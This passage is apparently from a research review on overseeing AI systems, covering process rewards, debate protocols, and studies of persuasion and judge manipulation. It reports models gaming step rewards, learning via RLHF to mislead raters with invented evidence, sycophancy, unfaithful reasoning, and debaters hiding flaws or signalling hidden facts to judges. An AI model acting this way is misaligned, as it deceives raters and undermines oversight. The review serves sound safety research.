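Zhang and colleagues got better results from automatic labels by keeping only the solutions where the model judge and Monte Carlo estimation agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60 percent of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A newer paper, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), reports that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench, and that a reward model trained on automatically inferred labels did very poorly on it.

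Outside mathematics, steps are less clearly right or wrong. An agent may open a file that turns out to be irrelevant, which is neither progress nor a mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a human-labeled benchmark for agents that use tools, labels such steps neutral. It found that current models have difficulty distinguishing neutral steps from errors and tend to label steps correct. Step scores still added useful information to outcome scores for choosing among several attempts. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), however, step rewards hardly distinguished a coding agent's successes from its failures, averaging 0.489 on tasks it solved and 0.482 on tasks it didn't.

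### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek used no step-level rewards when it trained a model to reason. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on code. A first version, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with no human-written reasoning to imitate.

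DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a process reward model learns to exploit it, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model, which takes computing power and complicates the training. DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at reranking finished answers, but judged this benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The company added that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

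The first two reasons match the experience of other researchers. Zheng and colleagues had to have a model redraw the step boundaries before their experts could label solutions consistently, because some solutions came in fragments and others in long paragraphs. There is now a good deal of evidence for the third reason as well:

- In *PAPO* (2026), a model trained on step rewards alone fell to 2.4 percent accuracy on OlympiadBench. When stuck on a problem, it switched to memorized text that scored well and confidently answered a different problem.
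- *Stop Summation* (2025) describes models that learned to put everything into one enormous step, or to write only "Thank you." Its remedy was to combine the step rewards with a check of the final answer.
- *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar one-step and empty answers, from reward models trained with and without human step labels.
- In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step reward kept rising during training while the agent's actual success rate peaked and then fell.

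If a solution is written as one long step, the reward model scores the whole solution at once, which checking each step was meant to avoid.

These failures count against using a learned process reward model as the only reward. They are less relevant to human judgments of steps, which Lightman and colleagues used to choose among solutions and never for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's alternative also depends on having answers that a program can check. The company acknowledges that its reliable reward methods don't extend well to open-ended work such as long-form writing, for which it used reward models. A summary of a new clinical trial has no answer key, so a rater has to check it by looking at something other than the final answer.

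### What the rater still has to know

Process supervision mainly helps with long outputs. A rater checking step 14 of a solution needs to remember the problem and what the earlier steps established, but can judge one inference at a time. Task decomposition lets different people take different parts, whereas in process supervision each step depends on the ones before it.

Checking each step requires more judgments: PRM800K contains about 11 labels per solution, while outcome supervision needs only one. Lightman and colleagues point out that the extra work may be small when the answer is unknown, because a rater checking whether a whole solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway. Step checking compares less favorably when a program can check the answer, since outcome supervision then needs no human rater.

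Each judgment also needs a competent rater. Uesato and colleagues asked 91 candidates to find the first major mistake in four solutions to grade-school math problems, and only 21 got at least three right. The doctoral-level raters for ProcessBench hesitated so much over olympiad problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, the researchers discarded about 30 percent of the solutions being checked, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed. Raters would have no reference solution for a problem that nobody has solved.

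Suppose the model reasons about the clinical trial in three steps: patients over 70 who took the drug had a fifth fewer hospital admissions, the difference is statistically significant, and therefore the drug works in patients over 70. A rater with no statistical training could check the first two steps against the report and see nothing wrong with the third. The problem is that the investigators chose this age group after seeing the data, which no step mentions. Zheng and colleagues told their raters to count a missing condition or justification as an error, but raters can only do that if they know the condition or justification is needed.

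### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

Another example from Uesato and colleagues raises a different problem, a correct answer that the written steps don't explain. A boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet it travels, and it has 80 feet to go. The model multiplied 80 by 0.2 and wrote that the boat had taken in 1.6 liters, but on the next line it gave the correct final answer, 16.

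Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that it may not be faithful, because most of the computation happens inside the neural network and the text is only one product of it. They add that this caution matters most where a model might have reason to deceive. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list unfaithful reasoning among the known ways AI agents fail, and give the example of a medical report with made-up citations.

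Whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer matters more for some tasks than others. A mathematical proof is valid if each written step is valid, so a rater who has checked them all can accept the result however the model found it. But the written reasons for a recommendation are rarely enough to prove it right. A model might recommend a drug because most summaries in its training data were favorable, and then write five true statements in support. A rater could approve all five without learning why the model recommended the drug, or whether it would also recommend one that harms patients.

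Rewarding the written steps doesn't guarantee that the model relies on them. The reward applies to the text, so training favors steps that raters approve of. A model can produce such steps by reasoning well or by writing a good justification for an answer it reached some other way, and the step labels don't distinguish between the two.

Developers therefore have a reason to leave the reasoning out of some rewards. DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward on only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but based its safety reward on both the summary and the reasoning. It also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed several. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

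OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not give its automated graders the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, during reinforcement learning. It also said this reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that people or programs reading it are less able to tell what the model is doing. Withholding the reasoning from the graders removes a direct incentive for the model to write reasoning that scores well, but it also prevents the graders from doing what process supervision was designed to do, which is to reward sound steps and penalize bad ones.

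## What if no one can find the flaw in a long argument?

Checking an argument step by step works only if someone can tell which step is wrong. In a debate, the opposing debater has to do this. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. They found that a dishonest debater could often win because even a knowledgeable opponent couldn't say where the error was.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The debaters understood the answers, but the puzzles confused the judges. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free discussion, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team therefore made each debater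 support an answer with a few short claims, and limited the next round to one disputed claim.

### Changing what a claim means

Short claims are often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters learned to use this. Suppose Alice argues that the drug from the clinical trial is safe for the public, and makes two claims:

- No patients in the trial suffered liver damage.
- The patients in the trial were typical of the people who will take the drug.

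If Bob disputes the claim about liver damage, Alice says she meant the patients who finished the trial. If he disputes the claim that the patients were typical, she says she meant everyone who enrolled. She can defend either claim, but no single meaning makes both true.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made her claims. The copy doesn't know which claim he has disputed, so it can't choose whichever meaning would protect that claim. Bob asks whether "patients in the trial" includes people who left early, and either answer makes one of the claims false. If two copies answer differently, he can quote both answers to the judge.

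Developers can save copies of a model but not of a person, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered Bob's question. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice. In theory, it also extends the class of problems a judge can settle with perfect debaters from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

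### One flaw in a thousand steps

Cross-examination forces Alice to commit to a definite argument, but that helps little if Bob can't find the flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and one is wrong. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, so Alice wins 99.9 percent of the debates and training rewards her for lying. To have a 95 percent chance of catching her, Bob and the judge would have to check 950 different steps.

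If the judge sided with Bob whenever he insisted that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could win by saying the same about 1,000 correct steps. A judge who checks one step will almost always find it sound, whether or not the argument contains an error.

Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks a claim $A$ that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both of these:

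$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

The second statement means "if $A$, then $F$". Because $F$ is false, exactly one of the two statements is false, and finding out which one requires determining whether $A$ is true. Alice then supports each statement with two more, chosen so that a true statement gets two true supports and a false one gets one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false.

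Another example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. Efficient tests show that it is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Alice can claim that it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. To tell which claim is false, Bob would have to do a calculation that is far too large to be practical.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. Their dishonest physics arguments were harder to spot, and they believed they could construct one for every puzzle they were studying. Honest arguments were long too, and one had about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single statement.

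Bob could try to convince the judge that Alice's approach is suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

The team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. Their experiments therefore show that skilled human debaters can use the strategy, but not how often it would succeed.

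### The same problem in task decomposition

Decomposition can fail this way even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose a person using iterated amplification wants to know whether a large number is prime. They divide the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and ask copies of the model whether each range contains a factor. The number is the product of two large primes, so exactly one range does.

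The model can't find the factor, so its best answer for every range is "no", which is right 999 times out of 1,000. The person combines the 1,000 "no" answers and concludes that the number is prime. The same model might have run a quick test and given the right answer if the person had asked it directly whether the number was prime.

Barnes explained that a decomposition can include questions the model doesn't know how to answer, and that people can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. She and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument if it was small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. Later protocols build on these two cases. Doubly-efficient debate requires an argument that the debaters can write out in full, while prover-estimator debate requires one that survives a few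 errors.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In the simplest version of the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, both debaters receive the same instructions for solving a problem. Alice writes out the result of every step. Bob carries out the steps himself and points to the first one where her result is wrong. The human checks only that step.

Alice can't hide a flaw by choosing confusing subclaims, because the instructions determine the steps and Bob can perform each one. With 1,000 steps, Bob performs about 1,000 steps and the human makes one judgment. More generally, the honest debater's work grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the number of human judgments stays constant. If the human always answers the same question in the same way, the honest debater always wins, no matter how powerful its opponent is. A rater could therefore oversee the drafting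 of a thousand-page contract while reading no more sentences than for a ten-page one.

For human answers that vary, the protocol has Alice state the probability that a person would say yes at each step. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the numbers. If Bob disputes a probability that concerns human judgment, the judge collects

$$192\,d^2\log 100$$

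human answers to the same question, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. $K$ measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in these probabilities. Even with $K = 1$, this comes to about 20 million answers. The number doesn't grow with the length of the task, and a practical version might need far fewer, but a constant number of judgments isn't necessarily a small one.

Holland and colleagues also found that Alice could shift her probabilities slightly without affecting who wins, and use the shifts to pass hidden information to the judge. The amount of hidden information can grow with every round, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the debate was harmless.

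The protocol's main drawback is that it requires the argument to be written out. An AI writing code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident in answers they couldn't explain to a layperson in a reasonable time. Doubly-efficient debate can't verify such answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related protocols that use a single model with no opponent.

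### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters skip most of the argument again. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
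2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how their errors are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

In the last round, Alice's payoff is

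$$s\,(h-p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability and $h$ is 1 if the human judges the subclaim true and 0 if not. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if Alice said "too low" and $-1$ if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, a similar payoff compares Bob's previous estimate with what his new probabilities imply, so Alice earns something if she predicts the direction in which he contradicts himself. She also gets an opening reward that is larger on average when Bob's first estimate favors her answer.

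Now suppose Alice offers her 1,000-step argument. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives every step a probability of 99.9 percent and the conclusion a probability of zero. Alice gets no opening reward, and she can't profit from a contradiction because Bob's estimates are consistent. If she picks a step and says "too low", she gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. Her average payoff is

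$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0$$

Saying "too high" also gives zero. She could gain only if she knew better than Bob where the flaw was, so she gains nothing by hiding it so well that she can't find it herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can hold her down in this way, on average across questions, with computing power comparable to hers. But the bound on Bob's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so to reach 1,000 steps, the debaters would have to split claims into only a few subclaims per round. The proof also uses the true answers to construct Bob, which nobody would have in practice, so it doesn't show that training would find such a Bob.

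### Arguments that one error can overturn

The protocol also has to let an honest Alice win. Suppose all 1,000 of her steps are correct and Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points off on each step, so Alice gains just 0.001 by challenging his estimate for a step.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume stability, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

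$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This must hold however the errors are related. Suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would require a quarter of the favorable studies to be wrong. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning the majority is at most 4 percent, so $\rho$ is 4.

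The claim that none of 1,000 patients suffered liver damage is much less stable. Each patient could have only a 0.1 percent chance of liver damage even if one of them certainly had it, so $\rho$ is 1,000. A majority of 50 studies out of 99 is also fragile, because one bad study would reverse it.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Alice needs only one stable way to split the claim, but for some true claims she may not be able to find one. The researchers suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical proofs, which usually depend on every step. Their original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which they corrected in a revision dated July 2026.

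*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support her, when in fact most of them don't. At least a quarter of the studies she relies on must then fail to support her, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim. With three levels of similar arguments, he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching her in each debate, and about 190 debates give him a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once. If each argument has 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would mean checking about 970,000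 statements. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works on each individual question, not just on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for judgments. If all 1,000 steps of an argument must hold, Bob and the human together need to check a number of steps proportional to the total. The limit applies to doubly-efficient debate too, where Bob does nearly all of the checking. Barnes and Christiano's hardest case therefore remains unsolved when the argument is too long for either debater to work through.

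### What researchers have tested

Obfuscated arguments have appeared in real debates between people, but support for the newer protocols is mathematical. In May 2026, AISI's research agenda still described prover-estimator debate as not "empirically tested" and called for trials with human participants. AISI also proposed experiments on whether small changes to the inputs change a protocol's result, and said it knew of no earlier work on this. Cross-examination needs further testing too, since later human studies, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, did not use it.

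The July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper still lists training experiments with language models as future work, and Li and colleagues' October paper contains only proofs. For such experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend taking Bob's probabilities from repeated samples of a model's answers, or from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. They also recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy.

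## Can a persuasive model win over raters even in a debate?

A debater who finds the flaw in an argument still has to convince the judge that it is a flaw. The judge may side with the other debater because that debater sounds more certain or gives more reasons. Models can learn to persuade this way from ordinary RLHF, even if nobody intends it.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well raters could judge small models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run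 the program and write their own tests.

For the passages, the researchers trained two versions of the model, one with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments to do the same for programs, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed two simple tests, which is much how raters had checked programs in a pilot study.

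| Task and source of the reward | Raters' errors, before → after RLHF (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After the models were trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate. With the first reward model, raters then misjudged more than half of the questions, which is worse than chance. They hadn't stopped trying, since they used the full three minutes on each passage question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

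The trained models invented more believable evidence, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Programs written after training were harder to read, so raters relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote.

When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The models were small even for 2024, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. But developers can't rely on a simple detector to find such outputs. One method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on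 the programs from these models.

### Agreeing with the rater

Sycophancy can also win a rater's approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers said they didn't think the answer was right and asked if the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or argument when the user claimed to have written it.

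To see whether raters encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 labeled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. The researchers then used these labels to predict which response the rater had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses.

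Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for this when analyzing three preference datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore seem to reward false agreement only in some situations. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that reward models favored agreement with a false opinion on a minority of prompts.

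Two debaters can't both agree with the judge on the disputed question. But if the judge already has an opinion, the debater who shares it starts with an advantage, and that debater may be wrong. In Carro and colleagues' study, participants became more accurate after a debate even though half of them began with a false belief about the topic, so a debate can overcome some of this advantage.

### How persuasive are current models?

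*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with highly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win cash prizes.

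They moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points further. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and a model increased it by about 21 pence.

The models' advantage came largely from how much they wrote. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

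The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

Most of the change in opinion had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. This fading would not protect a training process, because raters record their judgments immediately. However, the participants were giving opinions on policy instead of answering questions with known answers, and nobody pointed out the model's errors to them, as an opponent can in a debate.

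### What must the judge be able to do?

Exposing a false claim helps only if the judge gives the evidence more weight than a confident reply. After Bob quotes page 212 of the trial report, Alice can still try to explain away the liver damage.

Bob also needs enough space to answer. Suppose Alice makes twelve claims in a turn, and Bob needs three sentences to refute each. If both have the same word limit, he has to leave most unanswered. Irving and colleagues' game avoids this by following a single disputed point, but debates in ordinary language often let each side raise several points at once.

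Persuasion may help the honest side more, as it seemed to in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But in that experiment, software verified quotations from a passage the judges couldn't see, which gave them something reliable to compare. Verified quotations are less helpful to a judge who has to weigh competing interpretations of the same facts.

### Debates with one manipulated side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested such judges with four detective stories. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One debater accuses the real thief, Fiona Duncan, whose high heels would leave marks in the bedroom carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide a necklace.

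A language model played each debater and spoke three times, first to describe the case, then to accuse its suspect, and then to answer the other side. Both debaters could use any fact from the story but could not invent any. The judges were people who had not read the story.

Every story had one ordinary debate and sixteen manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. To manipulate a debate, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and answer using one of four tactics. They applied each tactic equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, so that they could separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of being right.

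| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift toward the manipulated side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept judging later evidence against one early point | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as offering only two explanations when there were more | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
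| Verbosity | Added a second reason and more supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The analysis included 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit's accuser. Across all four tactics, judgments moved 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, but each had only about 75 judges, too few to measure an effect of this size reliably. The results also don't show that any one tactic works better than the others.

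Judges chose the first speaker 66.9 percent of the time when that speaker used a tactic, and 49.7 percent when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point shift is half of this difference. In ordinary debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8 percent of the time, so tactics didn't visibly help the first speaker, and the whole difference came from debates where the second speaker used them. But only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the 70.8 percent figure could be off by about ten points in either direction.

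Liu and colleagues also tested each manipulated debate on six model judges before showing it to people. They kept the debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise they rewrote it. The 8.6 points probably overstate what the same tactics would achieve without this selection, though a model trained to win debates would also keep whatever tactics worked.

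### Was this a fair test of debate?

When the researchers rewrote one side of a debate, they left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the tactics. For example, if one debater hid a weak point behind legal language, the other could not say so in plain words. The experiment shows that these tactics still have an effect when an opponent is present, but it doesn't test them against an opponent who exposes them.

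Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it is hard to classify as manipulation. The longer side gave an additional reason supported by facts from the story, which might persuade a sensible judge. Equal word limits would also remove much of this advantage.

Even in debates without manipulation, the judges identified the culprit's accuser only about 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Rhetoric may matter more when the judge is unsure, so manipulation could have a smaller effect in debates that give the judge clearer evidence.

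Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. Speaking first may be an advantage, or the stories in which that debater spoke second may have been harder. The results can't separate these explanations because each story was debated in only one order, with that debater first in two stories and second in the other two. Separating them would require debating each story in both orders.

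Warning people about manipulation might not help much. After giving their verdicts, 55 percent of the people who had judged a manipulated debate reported biased arguments, compared with 49 percent of those who had judged an ordinary one. Only 30 percent of the people who had judged a manipulated debate could say which side had used a tactic. Those who could chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest. But their verdicts were no more accurate, because the side using the tactic was right in half of the debates. People who said they were familiar with a tactic were just as likely as others to side with the debater using it.

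Attention to the evidence may be more useful. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence for their verdict chose correctly, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave another reason. But in the quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but did not test this.

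### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater can also influence a judge without fallacies or false claims. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which isn't part of the question. Many true facts would prove the bridge unsafe, so the debater chooses the ones that also point to poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe the claim about maintenance, which nobody has examined.

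The same could happen with the clinical trial. Bob can win the dispute about side effects by truthfully describing the patients with liver damage. If he also mentions a particular hospital whenever one of them was treated there, the rater may start to think that the hospital was careless. That impression could affect how the rater judges the next summary, which is about another trial at the same hospital.

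A debater has good reason to correct an opponent's selective evidence when it affects the verdict. If Alice mentions only the mild side effects, Bob can win by mentioning the serious ones. But because the game is zero-sum, neither debater gains anything by keeping the judge's beliefs accurate on matters that don't affect who wins.

The hidden signals that Holland and colleagues found in doubly-efficient debate are a formal version of this problem. Honest estimates vary slightly because they come from limited samples, so the rules must tolerate small differences. Alice can use this tolerance to signal a hidden fact by reporting every probability slightly too high if it is true and slightly too low if it is false. A judge who knew what to look for could detect the pattern over many steps.

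The researchers prove that Alice's chance of winning barely changes if each shift is smaller than

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{16d}$$

where $d$ is the same number as in the formula for how many human answers the judge collects. The amount of information about the hidden fact grows roughly in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, until it levels off.

In the least sensitive case considered, $d$ is 150 and the largest safe shift is about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, so Alice would need an extremely long debate to convey even one yes-or-no fact clearly. The theorem doesn't measure the far greater freedom a debater has in ordinary language, where no rule determines which true examples to use or how much to emphasize them.

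It measures how much the debate record reveals about the hidden fact, whether or not the judge notices, so it also doesn't show that the judge reaches a wrong verdict or forms a false belief. It is reasonable to worry that a debater could steer a person by telling selective truths, but Holland and colleagues did not test this on people.

One proposal is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over many steps, as well as individual errors. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, while a constant shift remains. With a window of 10,000 steps, Bob could catch shifts about a hundred times smaller than he could by challenging single steps, though the judge would have more to check. Alice might still avoid detection by shifting some probabilities up and others down in a prearranged pattern, since those shifts would also cancel out.

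### Could manipulation on both sides cancel out?

If both debaters can use the same tactics, perhaps neither gains from them. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, using a tactic multiplies a debater's odds of winning by about 1.44. Suppose an honest debater would win 60 percent of debates when neither side uses a tactic. If only the dishonest debater uses one, the honest debater wins 51 percent. If both do, the effects cancel and the honest debater wins 60 percent again.

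The experiment didn't test this prediction, because no debate had tactics on both sides. The prediction depends on two assumptions that could be false: that a tactic helps either side equally, and that a second tactic doesn't change the effect of the first. Technical language on both sides might leave the judge unable to follow the evidence, which would push the result toward 50 percent instead of back to 60. A dishonest debater may also gain more from rhetoric because it has less evidence to offer. But the honest debater can use persuasion to draw attention to the decisive fact, which may be why Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate.

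Judges were right about 52 percent of the time in manipulated debates, almost the same as in ordinary ones, because the tactics pushed them toward the truth as often as away from it. But the side using the tactics won about 59 percent of the debates. If developers used these verdicts as rewards, a model would gain from using the tactics whichever side it argued. These results don't establish what models would learn from such rewards over long training.

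Even if the debaters' manipulation canceled out completely, judges would only be as accurate as they were without it, which in these debates was close to chance. Canceling also wouldn't solve the problem in the bridge example, where the opponent has no reason to object.

To test the reply properly, researchers would need to compare debates in which both sides, one side, or neither side uses manipulative tactics. The opponents would need to read and answer each other's actual words. Researchers could then see whether pointing out a fallacy restores the judge's accuracy or becomes another persuasive move that a dishonest debater can also make.

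## What happens when a model is trained for long against a weak judge?

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. During training, each batch of verdicts shifts the model toward whatever the judge accepts.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge accept it, right or wrong. A test on 500 answers has a 61 percent chance of including none of these, so the judge may look reliable. Suppose also that the judge accepts 70 percent of other answers, and that each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. The odds of the phrase appearing then grow by a factor of about 1.43 per round. After 20 rounds it appears in 56 percent of answers, and after 30 rounds in 98 percent. This process, called judge hacking, can start from an error too rare to show up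 in a single debate.

Wrong verdicts can also do damage when nobody exploits them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees only the judge's verdicts on its debates, never the right answers. They construct problems that such a learner can master after $d$ mistakes if every verdict is correct. If $k$ verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d \times k$. In ordinary learning from labels, a learner can limit the effect of $k$ wrong labels to about $k$ extra mistakes, plus smaller terms. These problems are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't indicate how often this happens in real training.

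### Training with a critic and without one

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate protects a weak judge during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace those of human raters. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Each round worked as follows:

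1. Alice reads a problem and writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique. He loses reward if it exceeds a limit, set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

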